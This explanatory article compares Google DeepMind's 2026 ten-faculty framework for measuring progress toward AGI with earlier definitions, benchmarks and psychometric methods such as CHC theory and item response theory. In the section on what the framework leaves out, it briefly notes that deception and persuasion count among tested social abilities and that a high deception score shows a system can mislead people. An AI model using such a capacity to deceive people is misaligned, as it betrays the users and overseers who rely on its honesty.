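# Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework for AGI compared with rival definitions and measures

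## What AGI means and what a measure of it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches the breadth and level of human ability. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it, but researchers do not agree on a precise definition or on how to tell how close a system is to it. Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning. It proposes testing AI systems on each faculty and comparing the results with those of a large sample of people. Other researchers had already offered measures based on different ideas of what general intelligence is. The disagreement goes back to the first uses of the term.

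### Origins of the term

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in 1997 in a conference paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared an arms race in which factories and armies would run without people, and the definition fits that fear. Advanced artificial general intelligence meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. What mattered was that they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. (Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", so its practical origin is easy to miss.)

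Gubrud's paper soon fell into obscurity, according to the *Fortune* article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). The term caught on through a book title instead. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on machines with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he found this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. In the published book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin presented the phrase as a name for a body of work that did not yet have one.

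The book's definition of AGI requires some self-understanding and self-control, skill at many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and the capacity to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition requires a machine to be able to replace human intelligence at work. A machine trained in every existing job in industry and the army would meet Gubrud's definition, but it would fail the book's if it could not learn to solve new kinds of problem. A machine that learned quickly but had not yet learned any trade would meet the book's definition and fail Gubrud's.

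Legg later defined AGI more loosely, as AI that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Kahn points out that this leaves open which things and which people.

### Levels of AGI

DeepMind gave its first detailed answer in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg again co-authored. The paper reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew up principles for a better one. A system should be judged by what it can do, regardless of how it works. It doesn't need a body, but it must handle metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. A system that has demonstrated the required abilities can qualify without being deployed, since laws or customs may keep a capable system out of use. The tasks used to test it should resemble tasks people value in real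 life, even where those are harder to score.

Morris and colleagues then placed systems on two axes, performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The table shows their levels with some of their examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
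|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None yet |

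A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them "Emerging AGI". They thought the Competent level came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work, belonged two levels higher.

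The scheme did not include a way to measure generality. Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master, or whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too, but they gave no figure. They also did not propose a benchmark, arguing that the job was too complex and needed people from many institutions and disciplines. The placements in their table are therefore informed estimates, and there is no procedure for settling disagreements about a system's level.

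Another objection is that the breadth axis has only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raised this objection in 2025 and proposed five steps of generality for AI agents instead. DeepMind's 2026 framework addresses a different gap by proposing ten faculties that a test of breadth has to cover.

### Definition, test and threshold

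People arguing about whether AGI has arrived often confuse a definition, a test and a threshold. For fever, the definition is an abnormally high body temperature, the test is a thermometer reading, and the threshold doctors commonly use is about 38°C. People can agree on any one of these and still disagree about the others.

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 because intelligence was so hard to define. In his imitation game, a machine passes if a judge who reads its typed conversation with a person cannot reliably tell which is the machine. Kahn recounts that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed a live contest of this kind in 2014 while lacking most other human abilities. So a system can pass a test of intelligence without coming near what most researchers mean by AGI.

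Some thresholds for AGI are sums of money, with hardly any definition of AGI behind them. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, and noted that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Kahn also cites a 2024 report in The Information that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Both thresholds are easy to check, but a very successful narrow product might reach either one, and reaching it would not show what else the system can do.

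Burnell and colleagues set no threshold for AGI, although Kahn writes that, on DeepMind's account, a system would have to match the human median in all ten faculties to qualify. They say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, which makes the median look like a minimum requirement, but they do not say that passing it is enough. They say only that a system above the median in every faculty would probably perform well in many real situations, and even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

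### What a measurement involves

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, becomes a benchmark when researchers give its fifteen problems to a model and count the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on that year's problems.

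The score is informative only if the problems were new to the model. Competition problems and their solutions soon appear online, and a model trained on them could repeat an answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. The usual remedy is a held-out test, made of new problems that examiners write and keep private. Burnell and colleagues want such tests for all ten faculties and note that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public. They also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results, since outsiders cannot inspect private questions.

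To tell whether the model's score of 13.2 is better than people's, researchers still need a human baseline, which is the scores of a sample of people on the same tasks. A system's percentile is the percentage of that sample it outscores, so a system that outscores 840 people out of 1,000 is at the 84th percentile. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, used an expert baseline for the AIME, with an average of 6.24 and a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average) of 3.5. The model scored (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above that average, which they put at roughly the top 3% of experts. The same score would rank higher among ordinary adults. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults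 with at least an upper secondary education, so percentiles from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

The same model solved 41% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, against a human average of 64.2%. That is about one standard deviation below the average, in roughly the bottom 16% of people. Researchers call such unevenness, relative to the pattern of human abilities, jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues express it as a single number. They convert each score into standard deviations from the human average, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the results. For these two tasks the number is 1.50. It fell to 0.91 for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because that model solved 75% of the puzzles. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the experts in the mathematics baseline make the older model look less uneven than a shared baseline would. A low number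 also doesn't indicate ability, since a system equally poor at everything would score zero.

All of this assumes that the tests measure what their names suggest, a property known as construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, notes, for example, that a high score on an intelligence test may be irrelevant or even misleading if the test has low construct validity. Desai and colleagues found a likely case of low construct validity when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, as their only evidence on bias. But the models' ranking on BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A developer could apparently improve this "bias" score by building a model that reasons better.

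They found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. This matters for any attempt to measure faculties separately. The tests may not isolate the abilities they are named for, or the abilities themselves may rise and fall together.

The second pattern also appears in people. Pupils who do well in vocabulary tend to do well in arithmetic too, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single underlying variable, the g factor, to explain such correlations. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores. Researchers still dispute whether this factor corresponds to a real capacity in the mind or merely summarises many overlapping ones. Krakauer ran a similar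 analysis on 19 AI models and five benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. The two figures are hard to compare because developers build each AI model to improve on earlier ones, often with overlapping training text. Later models therefore tend to be better at everything, which alone would push the correlations up.

### Four positions

DeepMind's framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties and reports where a system ranks among people in each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and combines scores from ten domains, inspired by a psychological theory of human abilities, into a single "AGI Score". François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Work-based definitions, the best known of which is in OpenAI's charter,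 measure a system by the valuable work it can do at least as well as people.

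## DeepMind's framework: ten faculties and a comparison with people

Thirteen people, led by research scientist Ryan Burnell, wrote DeepMind's paper, dated 16 March 2026. Burnell and co-author Oran Kelly, a product manager, announced it the next day, along with a public contest to build some of the tests the framework needs.

Burnell and colleagues argue that there is no clear way to measure progress toward AGI. As a result, they say, people often underestimate or overhype today's systems, and policymakers have little evidence on which to base good rules. They add that existing measures, such as Chollet's work and the AGI Score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

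To cover that breadth, they turn to psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which have studied human thinking through experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. They use this research to list what a generally intelligent system should be able to do, however it works internally. They consider the human mind an imperfect guide, because some features of human thinking may be irrelevant to machines and AI systems probably have processes that people lack. They therefore call the list a starting point, and in the announcement Burnell and Kelly describe cognitive science as "one important piece of the puzzle".

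### The ten faculties

The framework has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones. An appendix divides each faculty into narrower abilities. Burnell and colleagues do not publish test tasks for these abilities, so the tasks in this table are only illustrations.

| Faculty | Definition | Some of its abilities | Example task |
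|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the environment | Recognising objects, locating sounds, understanding text | Count the bicycles in a photograph of a street |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing grammatically, speaking clearly, controlling a computer | Read a statement aloud so that it sounds like a question |
| Attention | Focusing limited resources on what matters | Staying focused, ignoring distractions, shifting focus | Give the direction of the middle arrow in a row, ignoring the others |
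| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning by watching, learning a language | Work out the grammar of an invented language from a few sentences |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Knowing facts, remembering events, remembering to carry out a plan | Act on an earlier instruction when a certain word appears |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy, finding the best explanation | Decide which of four conclusions follows from three premises |
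| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Knowing one's limits, judging confidence, correcting errors | Answer 100 questions and estimate the chance that each answer is right |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action toward goals | Planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks | Name the ink colour of the word RED when the ink is green |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in particular domains | Spotting new patterns, solving mathematical problems, making discoveries | Design an experiment to find out why a plant is dying |
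| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Reading social cues, inferring beliefs, negotiating | Predict where someone will look for keys that a friend has secretly moved |

The ink-colour exercise is the Stroop task, which the review *Executive Functions in Alzheimer Disease* lists among the most common tests of executive functions. People read a word more readily than they name its ink colour, so they have to hold back the word to give the colour.

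The arrow exercise is a flanker test. *Frontal White Matter Hyperintensities and Executive Functioning Performance in Older Adults* uses a version called the Flanker Inhibitory Control and Attention Test, which covers two of DeepMind's faculties. Burnell and colleagues class ignoring distracting sights as attention and suppressing a habitual response as an executive function. A system that fails the flanker test might be weak in either. To find out which, researchers would need further tasks, such as one with distracting images but no tempting wrong response.

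Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that learning and memory are also hard to separate, and they distinguish them by how a system fails. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has a memory problem. They count forgetting as a memory ability because a system that never discards outdated information stores and retrieves the rest less efficiently. They place working memory under executive functions because it involves manipulating information as well as holding it. The study of older adults tested working memory by having people sort a growing list of foods and animals by size and category.

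Perception and generation had to be adapted more for machines. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips, but a language model receives it directly, as short pieces called tokens. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception and propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Generation covers only how well a system produces an output, such as a sentence or a mouse click. Choosing the output involves other faculties, such as reasoning and planning.

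The list of outputs includes moving a body or a robot, which DeepMind's 2023 levels did not require. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and leave touch and smell for later versions. But they do not say which senses and outputs are required, so two testers could give the same text-only chatbot very different scores for perception and generation.

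Several researchers have since built tasks that illustrate what testing a faculty might involve. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), for example, includes 98 questions on learning, set in a world of made-up words. They test second-order generalisation, which means learning what kind of rule to expect. A child who finds that "ball", "cup" and "spoon" each name things of a similar shape may guess that the next new noun will too. Because the words are made up, a model can't recall their meanings from its training text.

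The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes a betting game for testing metacognition. The game uses a model's choices because the confidence it states when asked might have no effect on what it then does. For each question, the model can either abstain or answer and win or lose money. Suppose a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $3. To maximise its average winnings, the model should answer only if its chance p of being right satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3, which means p must be above 75%. By changing the stakes, a tester can work out the confidence implied by the model's choices. This assumes that the model is indifferent to risk and is trying to win as much as possible.

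For executive functions, zxsimon and a partner built a farming game. On each turn the player either gathers resources or works on a farm that will produce them later. Halfway through, the goal changes. Some models detected the change but kept to their old plan. In one game Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a mistake but kept building. The game shows a failure of flexibility that a question about the rules might not reveal.

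Tests of the composite faculties measure whether a system can use the basic faculties together. To solve a problem, a system has to understand it, retrieve relevant knowledge, break the problem into smaller goals, plan a series of steps and carry them out. A poor problem-solving score does not show which part of this process failed, but the scores for the basic faculties are supposed to help identify it. Because the faculties overlap, the ten scores are not independent, and one weakness can lower several of them. For example, a system that plans badly will probably do poorly on both executive functions and problem solving.

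### Testing systems and people

The evaluation has three stages. Researchers test an AI system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then place the system within the range of human scores.

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks:

- They should target specific abilities, so that a poor score points to a particular weakness.
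- They should ideally be private.
- An independent third party should audit them and the results.
- Their difficulty for people should vary. Some should test the limits of human ability, and others should be easy for people but hard for AI systems.
- Their structure and format should vary, for example between multiple-choice and open questions, text and images, or single answers and longer series of steps.

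The last requirement guards against scores that depend on a test's format. For instance, a system may be good at eliminating wrong options in multiple-choice questions but do much worse when it has to produce the answer itself. If all the reasoning tasks were multiple-choice, its reasoning score would partly reflect its skill at eliminating options.

Burnell and colleagues want a representative human sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States) because real situations often call for knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

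People and AI systems should work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and any worked examples. They should also have the same tools, since Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. If an AI system may use a calculator in a test of mathematical reasoning, the people it is compared with should be allowed one too.

### From raw scores to a profile

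An invented example shows how the results become a profile. Suppose 1,000 people take two reasoning tasks. On the deduction task, they answer an average of 24 out of 40 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 6. On the analogy task, they average 12 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 4. An AI system scores 33 on the deduction task and 10 on the analogy task.

Simply adding the scores would give more weight to deduction, which has twice as many questions. The researchers therefore convert each score into standard deviations from the human average. The system's converted scores are (33 − 24) / 6 = 1.5 for deduction and (10 − 12) / 4 = −0.5 for analogies, and its combined reasoning score is their mean, 0.5. The researchers calculate the same combined score for each of the 1,000 people and find that 718 score lower than the system, which puts it at about the 72nd percentile for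 reasoning.

This result depends on weighting the two tasks equally. If analogies counted twice as much as deduction, the combined score would fall to 0.17, or about the 57th percentile. Both percentiles assume bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks. Burnell and colleagues do not prescribe weights. They note that there are many ways to score a faculty, the simplest being to combine the results of its tasks.

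The researchers then repeat the process for the other nine faculties. Suppose the system reaches the 96th percentile in memory and the 22nd in metacognition, and falls between the 50th and 90th in the other eight. These ten results are its cognitive profile. A system with this profile knows a great deal but is poor at judging when it is wrong.

It also matches the first of three hypothetical patterns that Burnell and colleagues discuss, in which a system is below the human median in at least one faculty. They say such a system has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. In the second pattern, a system is above the median in all ten faculties and should do well in many real situations. In the third, a system is at the 99th percentile in all ten and could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. They would still scrutinise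 this third system further because no practical sample is likely to include the full extent of human ability.

The paper defines this last pattern inconsistently. The main text uses the 99th percentile, but the chart's caption describes a system that beats the best person in the sample in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues explain in a footnote that beating the best person would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. One exceptional participant can change the maximum a great deal. The 99th percentile is steadier, although in a sample of 1,000 it still depends on about ten people per faculty.

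### Item response theory

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated method, item response theory, could give more robust and informative scores than simple averaging. It estimates a test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, taking account of differences between the questions. They do not explain how they would use it, but other researchers have applied it to language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this formula for the probability of a correct answer:

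P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The value a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. The next table compares two questions of difficulty 0.

| Ability (θ) | Chance of success, low discrimination (a = 1) | Chance of success, high discrimination (a = 3) |
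|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |

A right answer to the high-discrimination question is stronger evidence of ability, because weak test-takers rarely get it right. Suppose System A answers only this question correctly and System B answers only the other one correctly, so both average 50%. To estimate System A's ability, researchers find the value of θ that makes its two answers most likely. If its ability were 0, the chance of these answers would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. At an ability of 1, it would be 0.95 × 0.27, or about 0.26. The chance is highest at an ability of about 0.45, where it is 0.79 × 0.39, or about 0.31, so 0.45 is the best estimate. For System B, the best estimate is −0.45.

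If human abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, System A is at about the 67th percentile and System B at about the 33rd. Real tests need many more than two questions, but the example shows how systems with equal averages can rank far apart in a profile.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, added a third value, c, for the chance that a weak model gets a question right anyway, for example by guessing:

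P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c might be 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty would then have a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%.

Li and colleagues applied the formula to more than 3,000 language models on five public benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, two models had the same accuracy of 83.3% but ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate had done better on the harder questions, which also distinguished more sharply between stronger and weaker models. Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of them more than ten places, depending on the benchmark.

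But ten places is a small move among 3,000 models, and the correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.99 on one benchmark and 0.96 on another. For most models the method only refined the ranking, though the refinement seems real. When Li and colleagues split the WinoGrande questions at random into two halves, the two halves agreed more closely on rankings by ability (a correlation of 0.981) than on rankings by accuracy (0.943).

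The method can also shorten a test. Li and colleagues chose each new question to suit the model's estimated ability, since questions that are far too easy or far too hard add little information. On HellaSwag, another test of common sense, 41 questions were enough to give a close estimate of a model's result on 5,600. A shorter test would also help DeepMind keep its questions private, because each run would reveal fewer of them. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong answers in the answer key, so low discrimination can also be a sign of an error in the key.

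Before researchers can use the method, they have to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that this is a problem if the only test-takers are AI models. There may be only tens or hundreds of distinct models. Giving one model the same question 100 times makes its own result more precise, but it does not supply 100 independent test-takers. Li and colleagues could use thousands of models because those models' results on the same public benchmarks were already available, which would not be the case for a new private test.

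DeepMind's large human sample could supply the missing test-takers, but only if the same difficulty values fit both people and AI systems. They won't fit if people find one question easier than another and AI systems find the reverse. This is likely, since Burnell and colleagues deliberately ask for some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Takayama and Shimizu also caution that "ability" in these formulas means performance on a particular benchmark under particular conditions, not a general measure of intelligence.

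### How certain the scores are

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to report how uncertain each score is, whichever method they use. They name three main sources of uncertainty, one of which is the quality of the tasks, including the wording of the prompts and the variety of the questions. In early versions of the farming game, for example, zxsimon could not tell whether strong models did badly because they lacked the ability or because the prompt had failed to bring it out. zxsimon suggests testing each model with many different prompts and reporting the range of results.

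Another source is weak construct validity, which occurs when a task does not isolate its faculty, as with the flanker test, or when contamination inflates the scores. Repeating the test does not help, because the same flaw affects every run.

The last source is chance, because an AI system can give different answers to the same question, especially in complex tasks with many steps. In the invented example above, the system answered 33 of the 40 deduction questions correctly. If its score ranged from 31 to 35 on repeated tests, its percentile for reasoning would range from the 65th to the 78th. A rival system at the 70th percentile might then be no worse at reasoning. Averaging over many runs would narrow this range.

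### What the framework leaves out

Burnell and colleagues think researchers should also evaluate four characteristics that are not among the ten faculties. The first is speed. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it, and a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Speed depends partly on cognition, since a better strategy can lead to an answer sooner, but also on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend measuring speed alongside every faculty rather than as a separate one.

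Burnell and colleagues also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These include its willingness to take risks and how well it fits human values. The difference is clearest in social cognition, where the listed abilities include deception and persuasion, which they note could be harmful. A high score for deception would show that a system can mislead people, but not how often it does. They consider propensities critical for deployment decisions and governance, but say that a full account is beyond the paper's scope.

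Creativity is not one of the ten faculties because it is hard to define and score. Researchers often describe creative work as new and of high quality, but judgements of quality are subjective and differ between fields. Burnell and colleagues add that producing new and good work may simply be part of general intelligence. They cover some parts of creativity under other faculties, such as flexible thinking under executive functions and knowledge of the world under memory.

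Testing a system's faculties does not replace testing it on the job it will do. A company that plans to use an AI system for customer refunds still has to test it on refunds. Burnell and colleagues see the two kinds of test as complementary. Tests on real work can inform deployment decisions and help predict economic effects, while tests of faculties can help explain why a system fails.

### What remains to be shown

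The paper contains no scores for any real AI system. Its profiles are hypothetical, and so are the human scores behind them. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real profiles. Useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but the researchers found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The announcement also lists a gap for executive functions.

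Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that the ten faculties capture the main abilities a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit the list, and point out that some already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with laser pulses.

The link between the faculties and real-world performance is also unproven. Burnell and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect one. A system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding would probably do badly in complex dealings with people. But they say researchers still need to demonstrate these relationships and find out how much each faculty matters in practice. As zxsimon notes, a long record of research links people's test results to professional success, but very little research of this kind exists for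 language models. Until it does, a low score in a faculty shows that a system did worse than most people on certain tasks, but any conclusion about how it will perform at work is a prediction.

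## The psychometric definition: an AGI score built on human intelligence theory

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, five months before DeepMind's paper, also divides general intelligence into ten parts. Its 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of cognitive abilities.

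Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten parts, which they call domains, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. This theory belongs to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to a system's AGI Score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

### Factor analysis and CHC theory

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain people's results on many tests. In an invented example, a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, pattern puzzles and number series. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but some pairs of tests are more strongly related. The correlation is 0.64 between vocabulary and general knowledge, 0.64 between pattern puzzles and number series, and 0.32 for every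 other pair.

A single ability could not produce these figures, but two could. Suppose each test correlates at 0.8 with the ability behind it (statisticians call this its loading), and the two abilities correlate at 0.5 with each other. Two tests of the same ability should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and two tests of different abilities at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32. Researchers then name each ability by asking what its tests have in common. Vocabulary and general knowledge both draw on what a person has learned, an ability psychologists call crystallised intelligence. The puzzles and number series require people to solve unfamiliar problems, an ability called fluid intelligence.

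A larger set of tests yields more abilities. These also correlate with one another, so researchers can run the same analysis on them, which is how the theory came to have levels. Narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom, and broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence and visual processing, are above them. Some versions put the g factor at the top.

Treviño, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How do we measure attention?*, used the method to check whether tests measure what clinicians think they do. They gave 636 people 14 tests, looked for factors in the results of 357 of them, and checked the resulting model against the other 279. Repeating strings of digits and doing arithmetic each formed its own factor, separate from those for attention. Treviño and colleagues concluded that neither should count as a test of attention, although clinicians often use both as one. They could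 not settle whether a general ability lay behind all the factors, because models with and without one fitted the data equally well.

The founders of CHC theory disagreed on the same point. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) traces the theory to two bodies of work. Raymond Cattell and John Horn developed a theory of broad abilities that began with fluid and crystallised intelligence. In 1993 John Carroll published a similar classification of abilities after reanalysing more than 460 datasets. Carroll put g at the top and thought it might reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a mathematical artifact. Horn believed g was only a statistical abstraction. In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Carroll and Horn to accept a joint name, mainly because the teams behind two intelligence tests needed a common term.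 McGrew compares this to an arranged marriage and says both men were unhappy when people took it as a sign of agreement. He now recommends the plural, "CHC theories".

The number of broad abilities has also changed. According to the review *Giftedness*, Carroll's version had eight broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones, and a later version has 16 broad abilities. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with nine broad abilities and more than 100 narrow ones. The theory therefore did not require Hendrycks and colleagues to choose ten domains.

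Critics have also called the evidence for the theory circular. Woodcock and his co-authors used the theory to design their tests, then cited the results as support for it. McGrew, who worked on the tests himself, accepts that the criticism was fair in the early years but considers it moot now. He cites a later analysis of 66 tests from six different sets, taken by more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of all but one test. This is good evidence that the categories describe people's results on intelligence tests, but it is less independent than it looks because most major intelligence tests are now based on CHC theory.

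### Why Hendrycks and colleagues chose it

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on human intelligence because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, since it draws on over a century of factor analysis. It also comes with many tests that isolate narrow abilities. They prefer such tests to broad tasks, which a system might solve by using a strength to make up for a weakness.

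Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory's categories but don't assume that AI systems' scores correlate as people's do. In people, a high score for fluid reasoning strongly predicts high scores on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not be true of AI systems, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other domain and do not calculate a g factor. But psychologists formed the categories from correlations between people's scores, so it is unclear whether the same categories suit machines.

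The domains also depend on the version of the theory used. Older versions had one broad ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while newer ones have two. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the newer versions, so long-term memory accounts for 20 of the 100 points. But they combine three other broad abilities into a single domain for speed.

### The ten domains and two scores

The AGI Score is a list of tasks rather than a fixed, automatically graded dataset. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two examiners may get different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues published results for two OpenAI models that are now of historical interest, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

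| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and Writing | Recognising letters, understanding texts, writing essays, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematical Ability | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, inferring beliefs, planning, adapting to new rules | 0% | 7% |
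| Working Memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | Remembering new facts, stories and procedures in a later session | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Producing ideas and names quickly, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual Processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory Processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, judging rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
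| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The rules for awarding points differ from task to task. Science, which is part of General Knowledge, is worth 2 points. A typical question asks for the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 m/s, which is zero because the object is not accelerating. To count as proficient in a subject, a system needs the top mark of 5 on the Advanced Placement exams, which test American secondary-school students on college-level material. Proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns 1 point and proficiency in any two earns both, so a system that knows no biology can still get full marks for science.

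Hendrycks and colleagues test rule-finding, worth 4 points, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. They wrote the puzzles in two versions, one with images and one in words, and keep them private. On each version, a system earns 1 point if it reaches the human median, 2 points if it reaches the 90th percentile, and nothing if it scores below the median.

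GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that models did worse than most people on puzzles shown as images, but the best models beat most people on written descriptions of the same puzzles. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.) GPT-5 therefore probably earned both points on the written version. If so, it lost the other two because of weak visual processing, even though they count toward its reasoning score.

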